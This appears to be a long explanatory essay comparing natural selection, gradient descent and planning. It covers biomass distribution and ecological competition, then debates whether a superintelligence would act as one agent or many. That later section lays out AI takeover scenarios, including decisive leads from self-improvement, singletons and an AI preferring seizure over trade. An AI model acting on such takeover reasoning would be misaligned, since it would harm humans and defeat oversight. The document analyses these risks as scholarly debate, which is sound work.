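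Knowing which four changes to make is the hard part. A gene of 1,000 bases has about 3 trillion possible sets of four changes, and a biologist who had to test them one by one would do far worse than the bacteria. Planning beats blind search here only if the planner understands the gene well enough to rule out nearly all of them before testing.

Defenders of evolution also object to comparing it with an algorithm on a computer. A programmer who finds a genetic algorithm slow can switch to gradient descent, but nobody can switch off natural selection. A program also scores its candidates by a formula, which may leave out something important. Natural selection responds to every physical effect that changes the number of descendants, including effects no engineer would think to measure. This is an advantage over a careless simulation, but it does not make selection any faster at finding a good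 design, and engineers can also test their designs in the real world.

Variation is also less blind than it sounds. Brette points out that randomly changing 1% of the bits in a computer program would almost certainly break it. Organisms tolerate random changes much better. Brette infers that development must regulate itself, so that a mutation alters its course but rarely wrecks it. He thinks Darwin's explanation leaves out how organisms came to vary so usefully. Mutations can also copy whole genes, so that one copy can keep its old function while the other changes. Yudkowsky accepts that this can let a second complex protein evolve faster than a count of single bases would suggest.

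### Organisms and machines

In some respects, organisms still far outperform the machines engineers have built. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100, a chip used in many AI data centres, can draw 700 watts. A gut bacterium can build a complete copy of itself from simple nutrients in 20 minutes, and no factory does anything comparable. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird weighing less than a kilogram, flew about 13,560 km from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days without landing. A camera drone of similar weight usually has to land within an hour.

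In other areas, engineers are far ahead of evolution. The fastest human nerves carry signals at about 120 metres per second, and an optical fibre carries them more than a million times faster. Crops typically store around 1% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them, while ordinary solar panels turn more than 20% into electricity. Engineers reached that efficiency within about seventy years of the first practical silicon cell in 1954, whereas photosynthesis is billions of years old.

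A leaf has to grow from a seed, repair itself and survive being chewed, and a solar panel does none of this, so the two solve somewhat different problems. Engineers often outperform evolution by dropping requirements that an organism cannot drop. They also started with brains that evolution had built, and they inherit designs through teaching and writing, which spread much faster than genes.

Engineering is so much faster than evolution that evolution's failures are weak evidence about what a planner could not do. Evolution produced no radio in four billion years, but that is very little evidence that radios are hard to build. Its successes are better evidence, because they prove that something is physically possible. Since human brains exist, we know that matter can be arranged into a general intelligence that runs on 20 watts, but we don't know how long an engineer would need to find such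 an arrangement.

### Evolution, gradient descent and planning

Gradient descent is also blind, in that it does not look beyond the next step, but it gets far more information from each trial than evolution does. An individual's offspring count is a single number that reflects all its genes together. Gradient descent calculates, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error.

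The advantage of following the gradient over stepping at random grows with the number of parameters. In a network with a million parameters, a small random step typically changes the error by about a thousandth as much as an equally long step along the gradient, and half of the random steps increase the error. A population compensates by testing many variants at once.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Planning agent |
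|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | How many descendants each variant leaves | The slope of the error for every parameter | Predicted results, checked against real ones |
| Step size | Usually small, with occasional large changes such as copied genes | Small, in all parameters at once | Any size the agent can carry out |
| Memory | The genes now in the population | The current parameters, and often a running average of recent slopes | Records of past attempts, including failures |
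| Crossing a valley | By drift or a lucky double mutation | Through noise or momentum, if the valley is small | Deliberately, if its predictions are right |

The first two columns may not describe processes at the same level. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) argued that natural selection searched over the structure of the brain and the rules by which it learns. Gradient descent is a learning rule chosen by people, so its closer counterpart is learning within a lifetime. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, largely agreed, but noted that other writers think learning within a lifetime matters less. In the same discussion, a commenter called faul_sname compared gradient descent to the way gut bacteria find food. The bacteria tumble at random and then swim in a straight line, for longer when conditions are improving.

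Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought evolution might be the better comparison for future systems that learn how to learn, but that neither comparison would fit systems that deliberately redesign themselves. Such self-redesigning systems would belong in the third column.

Planning also has limits. A chess position typically allows about 30 moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both sides, means nearly 600 trillion sequences. No player can examine them all, so good players consider a few promising moves and judge the resulting positions by experience. When that judgement is wrong, looking further ahead may not help. An engineer can reroute a nerve on paper even if the intermediate stages would be harmful, which no giraffe lineage could do, but if the drawing leaves out a blood vessel, the patient may die. Engineers build prototypes to catch such mistakes, and planning then starts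 to resemble trial and selection.

### Language models with evolutionary search

Several recent AI systems combine blind search with planning. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes one that starts with a working computer program and a second program that scores it. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and their scores, then proposes changes. The system runs and scores the new versions, stores the promising ones, and shows some of these to the model in the next round.

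The language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so its changes often leave the program working and sometimes improve it. Brette found this missing from random changes to software. The model still cannot reliably predict which changes will help, so selection keeps the ones that do.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 grids of numbers with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied twice, his method handles 4 × 4 grids with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known result in about 75% and beat it in about 20%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovers about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

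They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On the two problems they tested this way, results got worse when the model kept starting from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and also when they used a smaller language model. Both the selection and the quality of the proposals therefore contributed.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, applies the method to a program that writes software. The program uses a language model to edit its own code, and tests on programming tasks measure how well each new version does. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on one set of tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them, including ones that scored worse than their parents. Some of these were ancestors of the best version. In the wild, a variant that does worse than its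 rivals usually disappears, so most populations lack this easy way to reach better designs through worse ones.

This kind of search can also be combined with gradient descent. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep a store of promising solutions to a problem, as AlphaEvolve does, and also use the solutions' scores to train the language model during the search. Their method improved on the best known bound for a problem about overlapping sets that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in the 1950s.

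All three systems depend on a score that a computer can calculate quickly. They can test thousands of programs in the time a breeder needs to raise one litter of puppies, but they would lose most of that advantage if each trial took a year.

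## Which organisms dominate the Earth's biomass

Natural selection has operated for nearly four billion years, and animals that plan are among its most recent products. If planning is a great advantage, we might expect the best planners to make up much of the living world. Biologists can check this by estimating biomass, the mass of living organisms. They usually count only the carbon, because water content varies widely among organisms.

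In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of studies into a census of the biomass in every kingdom of life. Their total is about 550 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) of carbon.

| Group | Carbon (Gt) | Likely range (Gt) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 375–540 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 7–700 |
| Fungi | 12 | 4–36 |
| Archaea (single cells that look like bacteria) | 7 | 0.5–90 |
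| Protists (mostly single cells, such as amoebas) | 4 | 1–16 |
| Animals | 2 | 0.4–10 |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 0.01–4 |

Humans account for 0.06 Gt of carbon, or about 0.01% of total biomass. Antarctic krill, a single species of small crustacean, account for about 0.05 Gt, as do all the world's termites combined. Marine arthropods, the group that includes krill, contain about half of all animal carbon, and fish contain another third.

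Researchers estimate the mass of bacteria in the sea by counting the cells in water samples from different depths, then multiplying by the volume of the ocean at each depth and by the carbon in a typical cell. An error in any of these quantities changes the result by a factor, so Bar-On and colleagues express uncertainty as a factor too. The tenfold uncertainty for bacteria means that the true figure could be anywhere from 7 to 700 Gt. The range for plants is narrow because the team could compare national forest surveys with satellite measurements. At the top of the bacterial range, bacteria would outweigh plants, but Bar-On and colleagues put the probability that plants come first at about 90%.

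Most of the uncertainty about bacteria comes from deep underground, where about 90% of their mass is and few people have drilled for samples. *A global perspective on bacterial diversity in the terrestrial deep subsurface* cites a later estimate of 23 to 31 Gt for all deep bacteria and archaea, about half of what researchers estimated earlier in 2018. It also cites the suggestion that life underground weighed about ten times as much as life at the surface until land plants evolved, roughly half a billion years ago. Plants may therefore have had the most biomass for only about an eighth of the history of life.

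### What mass measures

Land holds about 470 Gt of living carbon and the sea only about 6 Gt, yet plants on land and algae at sea produce roughly the same amount of new living matter each year, about 50 Gt of carbon each. They differ mainly in how long the carbon stays in living things. When the total is steady:

living mass = production per year × average time the carbon stays in living tissue

Carbon stays in land plants for an average of nine years (450 Gt divided by 50 Gt per year). Algae and other producers in the sea have a mass of only about 1 Gt, so carbon stays in them for about a week before something eats them or they die.

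Measuring by mass therefore gives more weight to organisms that retain their carbon. Stems and tree trunks make up about 70% of plant mass, and most of that is wood, which has little metabolic activity. *Physical and chemical controls on habitats for life in the deep subsurface* describes starvation as the normal condition of deep bacteria and puts their generation times at probably thousands of years. Most biomass belongs to organisms that cannot think, even if we exclude stems, trunks and deep bacteria. Plants would still come first, with about 150 Gt of roots and leaves compared with 12 Gt of fungi and 9 Gt of bacteria.

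### Mammals since 1850

Humans have done much better when compared only with other mammals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues, 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the mass of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. The total mass of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%, although only about 2% of their species have died out, so counting extinctions would miss most of the decline.

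Press summaries of the study give slightly different figures. Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025) reports that the biomass of humans and domesticated mammals increased "nearly fivefold", but growth from 200 to 1,100 million tonnes is 5.5-fold. Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) reports that the biomass of all wild mammals, on land and at sea, fell by about 70%, while the paper's own summary gives the decline only as more than twofold.

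These are also whole body weights, including water, so they can't be compared directly with the 2018 census. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), carbon makes up roughly one-sixth of a live animal's weight. The 1,100 million tonnes therefore contain about 0.18 Gt of carbon, close to the 0.16 Gt that Bar-On and colleagues found for humans and livestock.

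The biomass of wild mammals is the hardest to estimate. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) put those on land at about 20 million tonnes, with a likely range of 13 to 38 million. Critics extrapolated from local population densities and estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, rejected this figure as unreasonably high, noting that ten species accounted for about 85% of it. Even if the critics were right, humans and their animals would outweigh these wild mammals twentyfold.

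Estimates of biomass before humans spread are less certain. Bar-On and colleagues calculated that the total mass of mammals has roughly quadrupled since then, because people and cattle added far more than wild species lost. They relied on a 2008 estimate for the earlier period, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that the media and campaign groups have largely ignored its uncertainty. If wild herds were once much larger than that estimate, humans displaced more animals and the overall increase was smaller.

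### Influence

Humans have affected other species much more than our own biomass suggests. According to Bar-On and colleagues, the mass of plants has roughly halved since before civilisation began, mostly because people cleared or managed forests. The loss is about 450 Gt of carbon, or 7,500 times the carbon in all living humans. Crops, at about 10 Gt, replaced very little of it.

*Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) compares the mass of living things with that of the solid objects people have made and still use. This human-made mass, mostly concrete and gravel, was about 3% of the mass of life in 1900 and has since doubled roughly every 20 years. Elhacham and colleagues estimated that it would overtake the dry mass of all life, about 1,100 Gt, in 2020, give or take six years.

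The date depends on what one counts. Including the water in living things moves the crossing to about 2037, while counting rubble and other waste as human-made moves it to about 2013. The six-year uncertainty is one standard deviation, so there is roughly a one in three chance that the true date lies outside that range. The growth in human-made mass is harder to dispute. People add about 30 Gt per year, equivalent to each person adding more than their body weight every week. Almost all of this material is rearranged rock and minerals, and it replaces forest only where people build on forested land.

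Movement gives a similar result. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* multiplies the mass of each species by the distance it travels in a year. By this measure, the migration of wildebeest, gazelles and zebras across the Serengeti is about equal to the travel for a football World Cup. Humans move over 40 times as much biomass as all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods together, Nature Asia reports. At sea, the plankton and small fish that swim up and down every day move more biomass than all the land animals, and about as much as humans do on foot and on bicycles.

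Organisms without brains can also have influence on this scale. Cyanobacteria, which are single-celled, began to fill the air with oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, and nearly all animals now depend on it. But the oxygen took about two billion years to approach its present level, whereas humans halved the mass of plants in roughly ten thousand years. Humans could do this so quickly because they could teach each other techniques, such as clearing land with fire, within days.

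### Which species is the most successful?

In the dialogue that compares the usual view of evolution to a toaster, a sceptic asks a believer to name the most successful species. The believer suggests humans, of whom there are 8 billion, but there are more than 30 billion chickens. Ants number about 20 quadrillion, or 2.5 million for every person, but they belong to thousands of different species. The believer then tries the total amount of genetic material. The sceptic replies that a water flea has 25% more genes than a human, so someone stranded on an island with their own weight in water fleas would be the less successful party. (Bread wheat, with over 100,000 genes, would beat them both.)

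Finally, the believer ranks organisms by their power over the environment, which puts humans back at the top. The sceptic replies that mitochondria have no power over anything outside their host cells, yet live in nearly every animal, plant and fungus.

Flemming and Wuertz, in *Bacteria and archaea on Earth and their abundance in biofilms*, estimate that there are about 1.2 × 10³⁰ bacteria and archaea, or some 60 trillion for every ant. Adding their figure to the census gives a different leader for almost every measure:

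| Measure | Leader |
|---|---|
| Mass of carbon | Plants |
| Number of cells living on their own | Bacteria and archaea |
| Number of individual animals | Nematodes (roundworms), with only about 1% of animal mass |
| Number of named species | Insects, with about a million |
| Mass of a single animal species | Cattle and humans, with Antarctic krill close behind |
| Effect on other species in the past 10,000 years | Humans |

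None of these measures is fitness, so they don't support the sceptic's conclusion that evolution does not optimise anything. A gene variant that lengthens a wolf's legs competes with other variants of the same gene in other wolves. It doesn't become more common relative to those variants just because wolves as a whole outnumber chickens. Chickens and ants aren't in the same competition either, so comparing their totals doesn't show which is fitter.

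A species' numbers are a poor guide to its prospects. The chicken population, for example, depends on how many chickens people want to eat, and would collapse within a few years if people stopped eating them. The plants at the top of the biomass census are hundreds of thousands of species that shade and crowd one another, rather than a single competitor.

### Why selection does not maximise biomass

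Selection can even reduce a population's total mass. Suppose two types of yeast share a flask with 100 grams of sugar. The efficient type turns each gram of sugar into 0.5 grams of yeast. The fast type makes only 0.3 grams but eats twice as fast, so it grows 1.2 times as fast. If someone keeps moving a sample of the mixture to a fresh flask of sugar, the fast type takes over. Each new flask then yields 30 grams of yeast instead of 50.

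Thrifty cells have no advantage here, because their greedy neighbours can take any sugar they leave. They can have one if the cells do not share. Suppose each cell gets its own droplet of sugar, and the droplets are pooled once the sugar is gone. If a thrifty cell's droplet yields 50 units of yeast for every 30 from a greedy cell's, an equal mixture becomes 62.5% thrifty after one round. Real brewer's yeast behaves more like the greedy type. When sugar is plentiful, the yeast turns much of it into alcohol even if there is enough oxygen to burn it completely, and so gets only a small part of the available energy.

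Among trees, similar competition has the opposite effect on mass. If every tree in a forest stopped growing at 10 metres, the forest would catch about as much sunlight as it does at 30. But a tree that grew to 11 metres would shade its neighbours and leave more seeds, so trees keep adding wood. Some of the wood has other uses, such as lifting leaves out of the reach of grazing animals, but much of it is there because trees compete for light. Stems and trunks hold roughly 315 Gt of carbon, more than half of all the living carbon on Earth. In both yeast and trees, the change in total mass was a side effect of selection for outcompeting neighbours.

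### Why no species takes everything

If a variant with a 1% advantage can take over its own population, it is fair to ask why the best species does not take over the planet. One reason is that species need different things. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the basic mathematics in the 1920s. Imagine a lake that could support 1,500 roach if it had no perch, or 1,000 perch if it had no roach. Let *R* and *P* be the numbers of roach and perch, and let *a* measure how far they need the same food. The two populations stop growing when:

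R + aP = 1,500

P + aR = 1,000

If the roach and perch eat exactly the same food, *a* is 1 and the two equations cannot both hold. The roach keep increasing after the perch have reached their limit, and the perch die out. If half of their needs overlap, *a* is 0.5. When a few perch arrive in a lake with 1,500 roach, the roach compete with them as much as 750 perch would. That is below the perch's limit of 1,000, so the perch increase, and the lake settles at about 1,333 roach and 333 perch. The roach would need a limit of over 2,000, twice that of the perch, to keep the perch out completely.

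In the 1930s, the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in tubes. When two species fed in the same part of the tube, one died out, but that species could coexist with a third that fed mostly near the bottom. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that competing firms may all survive if each can adapt to a different niche.

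Trade-offs stop any one species from filling every niche. A plant that can put 10 grams a year into seeds could make ten seeds of 1 gram or ten thousand of 1 milligram. The large seeds hold enough food for a seedling to survive in deep shade, but the small ones are more likely to reach a new clearing, so no plant can do both as well as possible with the same 10 grams.

Parasites become more dangerous to a species as it grows more abundant. If a sick animal infects one other for every thousand animals in the area, a disease dies out where there are 500 animals and spreads where there are 2,000. Banana growers planted one variety, the Gros Michel, across much of Latin America. The plants were clones, so a soil fungus that could kill one could kill them all, and by about 1960 it had forced exporters to switch to another variety. Bar-On and colleagues did not estimate the biomass of parasites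 separately from that of their hosts, but they note that in some environments parasites may outweigh the top predators.

Energy and nutrients also limit every population. Animals typically turn only about a tenth of the energy they eat into flesh that the next animal in the food chain can eat, so lions cannot approach the mass of the grass that feeds their prey. Algae need about one atom of phosphorus for every 106 atoms of carbon, so once the phosphorus in the water runs out, more sunlight does not produce more algae. In the Southern Ocean the missing nutrient is often iron, and ships that spread dissolved iron there have set off visible blooms of algae.

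These limits do not fully explain why so many species of algae share the same water. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this puzzle the paradox of the plankton. Dozens of species in a well-mixed lake compete for light and a handful of nutrients, so the few best competitors should have excluded the rest.

Hutchinson proposed that the water changes too quickly for any one species to displace the others. A species with a 1% advantage needs about 924 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the algae. At one division per day, that takes two and a half years, or ten seasons, and a different species may have the advantage in each. Later work added other explanations. Viruses attack whichever species has become most common, and computer models have shown that competition for three or more nutrients can keep populations rising and falling indefinitely, even in constant water. Ecologists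 still disagree about how much each factor contributes.

### One ancestor

Over a longer timescale, the history of life looks much more like a takeover. In *The First World Takeover* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that everything alive today descends from one early replicator, a molecule or set of molecules that made copies of itself. Hanson agrees that the takeover was unusually complete, since no rival kind of life seems to have left any trace.

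The evidence for a shared ancestor is strong. All known organisms build proteins with nearly the same genetic code, although many other codes would work equally well. Bacteria can therefore make a protein from a human gene, and drug companies have used them to produce human insulin since the early 1980s.

Yudkowsky's argument is about influence rather than mass. Any mountain on the young Earth would have outweighed all the copies of the first replicator combined. Before the replicator appeared, he writes, the universe had no cumulative search. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did not pass its longevity on to other stars, whereas the replicator passed its features on to its copies. Some copies contained errors, and a few of those were better at copying themselves. Lifeless processes also optimise in the broad sense, as one of his readers objected, since rivers find short routes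 to the sea. But a river that finds a good route does not produce other rivers that start from it and improve on it.

He supports the point with a thought experiment. Imagine deleting the first few tonnes of primitive replicators and putting a few dozen modern cells in their place. The mass of life would shrink almost to nothing, but its designs would leap forward by billions of years. Yudkowsky thinks that the lost mass would return in "a handful of easy doublings". A few dozen bacteria would in fact need about 56 doublings to reach a few tonnes, but at one per day they would get there in under two months. (He also adds a worm, which would starve, as another reader pointed out, because its food had been deleted.)

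Common ancestry does not prove that our ancestor was better than its rivals. If several kinds of replicator competed for the same materials, one could have displaced the others by luck, just as drift can spread a gene variant through a whole population. Our ancestor may also have prevailed simply by being early. Darwin wrote in 1871 that if a suitable protein formed in a warm pond today, living things would immediately eat it. A new form of life would face the same danger, however good it might have become.

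Yudkowsky writes that "it was evolution that took over the world", since few if any copies of the original replicator are left. Its descendants diverged, and none of them is in charge. They now eat, infect and shade one another, and a rabbit's shared ancestry with foxes does not protect it from them. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky lists this as one possible result of a victory, in which the winner divides and changes, leaving a family of related lineages.

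### An agent that wanted mass

Suppose instead that a single agent controlled a large part of the Earth and wanted as much living mass of one kind, such as pine trees, as possible. (Whether an AI would be a single agent is a separate question.) It would not let wasteful strains displace efficient ones, as they do in the flask of yeast. It could carry phosphorus from places with too much to places with too little, and isolate diseased trees before an infection spread. It could spend fifty years building fertiliser factories that added no wood in the meantime. And because living mass equals the rate of production multiplied by how long that mass lasts, it could double the mass of its forests without extra sunlight by making the trees last twice as long.

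People have increased the total mass of mammals by farming cattle and other livestock. Our World in Data estimates that land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, compared with 1,100 million tonnes for all mammals today. It attributes the increase to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, more productive crops and cleared land. Farmers want meat and milk rather than mass for its own sake, and they usually slaughter an animal once feeding it for another month would cost more than it earns.

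The agent would still need carbon. The air contains about 900 Gt, and restoring the 450 Gt that plants have lost would take half that amount, although the sea would release some carbon to replace it. Taking much more would cool the planet and slow the trees' growth. Sunlight would be less of a constraint at first, because plants and algae store only 0.1–0.2% of the energy that reaches the surface.

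If the agent added energy from another source, such as nuclear reactors powering lamps for underground trees, nearly all of that energy would end up as heat. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. An extra 1% of heat therefore raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1%, or 0.7 °C. One per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs is about 1,200 trillion watts, about sixty times what humanity uses now. At six hundred times present use, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 7 °C, and the agent could not prevent this by planning better while it kept the trees and lamps on Earth.

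## Whether a superintelligence would act as one agent or many

People who think about the long-term future of AI disagree about whether an agent's aims or competition will better explain it. Pine trees, for example, could cover a continent because an agent wanted pines and planted them, or because pines shaded out everything else without anyone wanting it. If one superintelligence ends up in charge, its aims will explain most of what happens afterwards. If millions of AI systems compete, the outcome may depend more on which of them grow fastest, and it could be one that none of them wanted.

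Today, we can explain some outcomes by what people wanted, such as the Panama Canal. Others result from many people's separate plans, such as rush-hour traffic, which comes back every morning even though nobody wants it.

### The case for one agent

Much of the case for one agent depends on exact copying. Living things cannot copy their genes exactly, and a human child has about 60 new mutations. Computers can copy far more accurately with very little extra computation or storage. Before a copied program runs, the computer can calculate a 256-bit checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and compare it with the checksum of the original. A randomly damaged file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing this test. The checksum is 32 bytes long even for a terabyte file.

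A superintelligence with almost any aim would have a reason to take such precautions, because a copy with a different aim would spend resources on something else and might become a rival. It would also gain little from random mutations, since it could design improvements itself. If all its copies were identical, natural selection would have no heritable differences to act on, although it could still favour selfish systems among AIs that companies keep altering.

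Identical copies of an AI can have conflicting aims. When a chess program plays against a copy of itself, each selects moves to beat the other. Two identical AIs that each had the goal of keeping itself running would conflict if there was only enough power for one. Copies share an aim only if their goal refers to the same state of the world for all of them, such as the number of pine trees on Earth.

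Checksums also don't help when an AI rewrites itself to become more intelligent, because it changes the file on purpose. The new version might disagree with the old one about what counts as a pine tree. The AI would therefore face its own version of the problem people face in making an AI share their aims.

Defenders of the one-agent view reply that a superintelligence would have to risk changing its goal only a few times, before it made most of its copies. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of changing the goal, the goal would have a 95% chance of surviving five rewrites but less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The reply therefore holds only if a few large improvements are enough.

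In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) proposes that intelligent life from Earth will, more likely than not, eventually form a singleton. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop others from catching up. With good enough surveillance, including reliable lie detection, it could also prevent challenges from within, and might then last forever. Bostrom adds that human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and that this trend leads to a singleton if it continues.

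The trend is weaker evidence than the argument about a decisive lead. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up. Rome and Britain each dominated a large part of the world they knew and later lost it. However, emperors relied on governors and soldiers with ambitions of their own, and when they died, someone else took over. An AI that could copy itself exactly would have neither problem, so the fall of empires is only weak evidence of how long its rule would last.

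A singleton need not be one mind. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a moral code that everyone helps enforce. Even a superintelligent machine in sole control might let those living under it pursue conflicting goals, or use evolutionary algorithms to create diversity among its own parts.

A superintelligence might have to divide itself up. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth through optical fibre. For an AI that thought a million times faster than a person, this would be like waiting 28 hours. Distant parts of the AI would have to make most decisions without consulting one another, and they would act as one agent only as long as they shared the same aims.

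### How fast a lead grows

Bostrom's argument requires one agency to get far ahead. Suppose two AI projects start with equal resources, and let *g* be the difference between their growth rates. If both grow continuously, the ratio of their resources after *t* years is e^(gt). It reaches 100 to 1 when

t = ln 100 / g ≈ 4.6 / g

This takes about 460 years with a lead of 1% a year and 4.6 years with a lead of 100% a year. If "100% a year" instead means that the ratio grows smoothly and doubles each year, it takes about 6.6 years. The same mathematics applies to a gene variant with a 1% advantage, because its odds also grow by a constant factor.

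The model assumes that the leading project stays ahead throughout. That is implausible if it takes 460 years to reach a 100-to-1 lead, but much more plausible if it takes four or five.

It also assumes that the slower project never learns from the faster one. Suppose instead that the slower project copies everything the leader does after a fixed delay. The ratio then stops growing, and equals the amount by which the leader grows during the delay:

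| Time the leader takes to double | Lead if rivals are a month behind | Lead if rivals are a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 months | 1.26 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 1 month | 2 to 1 | 4,096 to 1 |

A head start of a few weeks is therefore harmless if AI improves slowly and could be decisive if it improves very fast. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about this in their 2008 debate. Yudkowsky imagined a state that was one day ahead in building digital researchers. Within a couple of hours, those researchers might have sped themselves up to a million times human speed, so that one day would give them about 2,700 years of thinking time.

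Hanson thought such a sudden lead unlikely. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was far ahead of its time and trying to improve itself, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few important ones from a small team.

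Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools did not speed up their own improvement enough. A better mouse saves a programmer some time, but the programmer still does the thinking. An AI that improved its own thinking could apply the whole gain to the next improvement. Engelbart's failure therefore shows that self-improving tools do not always lead to rapid self-improvement, but it is poor evidence about a system that could also replace the programmers.

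Hanson also argued that people who imagine a sudden takeover underestimate how much everyone depends on everyone else. An AI company that doubles in size has to buy more chips, so its success also enriches the chipmaker. Trade can benefit a weaker party even if the stronger one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or make 100 chairs in a day, while a person can write one report or make one chair. The AI could write ten reports in the time it takes to make one chair, so it gains by buying a chair from the person for fewer than ten reports.

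But a person might not be able to live on what the AI pays. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer worth the cost of feeding it. Trade also stops protecting the weaker party once the stronger one prefers taking to buying. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with a decisive advantage would gain 10 units of value by trading and 1,000 by taking over the universe.

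The model also leaves out alliances. Suppose five projects start with equal resources and one grows by 10% a year relative to each of the others. The other four together start with four times the leader's resources, so the leader needs 14 or 15 years to match them. That gives them time to regulate it, buy it or demand access to its discoveries. If the leader's resources double relative to theirs every year, they have only two years.

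Hanson warned that expecting a winner to take everything could make it happen. A project that believes its rivals will crush it has no reason to share discoveries with them or rely on them for parts. Yudkowsky replied that this applies only to technologies that progress moderately fast, where sharing can prevent a runaway lead. He thought AI probably involved sudden jumps, after which the leader could take over even if everyone had shared until then. Hanson answered that a claim so far out of line with earlier technologies needed a much better argument than he had yet seen.

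A reader of Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* (2008) suggested that Yudkowsky and Hanson also wanted different things. On this reading, Hanson cares more about total wellbeing, so a crowded, competitive future could suit him, while Yudkowsky cares more about average wellbeing, which a singleton could protect by limiting the population. This might explain why they disagree about whether a singleton would be good, but it doesn't affect whether one will form.

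### The case for many agents

People who argue that an AI could suddenly take over often cite human evolution. Once humans had evolved, they soon surpassed every other animal at many things. With machines, for example, they can fly faster and higher and carry heavier loads than any bird. By analogy, an AI that crossed a similar threshold might soon surpass everyone else.

Humans outcompeted all the other animals as a species rather than individually, by learning from one another and passing on what they had learned. If the analogy with human evolution holds, we should expect a large population of AIs to surpass humanity, but the analogy doesn't support the idea that one AI would also surpass all the others.

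This objection is right about what the analogy shows, but a single AI could still take over for a different reason. Humans had to remain a population because nobody can copy a skilled hunter's brain, and a hunter who lived for a thousand years would still have only two hands. An AI that can copy itself could get many of the advantages of a population without sharing power. The argument for this has to rest on facts about software rather than on the analogy with our ancestors.

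Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give a broader argument for many agents. They think the idea of a single titanic mind is "almost certainly wrong", because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language allowed people to build on the knowledge of earlier generations. Writing and bureaucracy then let people run systems that no one person understood. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries, for example, did not need to know how the accounts kept the economy going.

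They also claim that primates' intelligence increased with the size of their groups rather than with the difficulty of their habitats. Biologists dispute this because some comparisons between species find that diet predicts brain size better than group size does. The examples of language and writing do not depend on this claim.

Evans and colleagues also find something like a society inside individual AI systems. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In earlier work on two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the researchers found that these steps often resembled a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Encouraging this style made the models more accurate. Models rewarded only for correct answers also began to use the style more, without any training in debate.

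This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would consist of many agents, because all the voices in such a debate contribute to the same answer. Similarly, a chess player who considers what their opponent would do takes another point of view but is still a single player with one aim.

It is also unclear whether a population of AIs that cooperated perfectly would outcompete a more diverse one. Copies in a uniform population wouldn't waste effort guarding against each other, but in a diverse population, different specialists could trade, and some AIs could ally with people against other AIs.

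Humans might be in danger whether a superintelligence acts as one agent or many. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the nineteenth century. Hunters competed to sell them, so a hunter who spared a flock usually left it for someone else to shoot, and the last known bird died in a zoo in 1914. People destroyed the species without a common plan, and their rivalry probably sped up the extinction.

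Some people expect property rights and the rule of law to protect humans in a world with many AIs, as they protect people from more powerful people today. Those institutions have done much less for animals, which cannot own property and can themselves be owned. They would protect humans better if humans could keep owning property, and much less if AIs eventually wrote the rules for one another.

### Genomes, bodies and colonies

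Evolution can turn many potential rivals into something that acts as one agent, such as an animal. Biologists call the largest of these changes major transitions. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and solitary insects formed colonies. In each case, the parts lost most of their chances to reproduce on their own.

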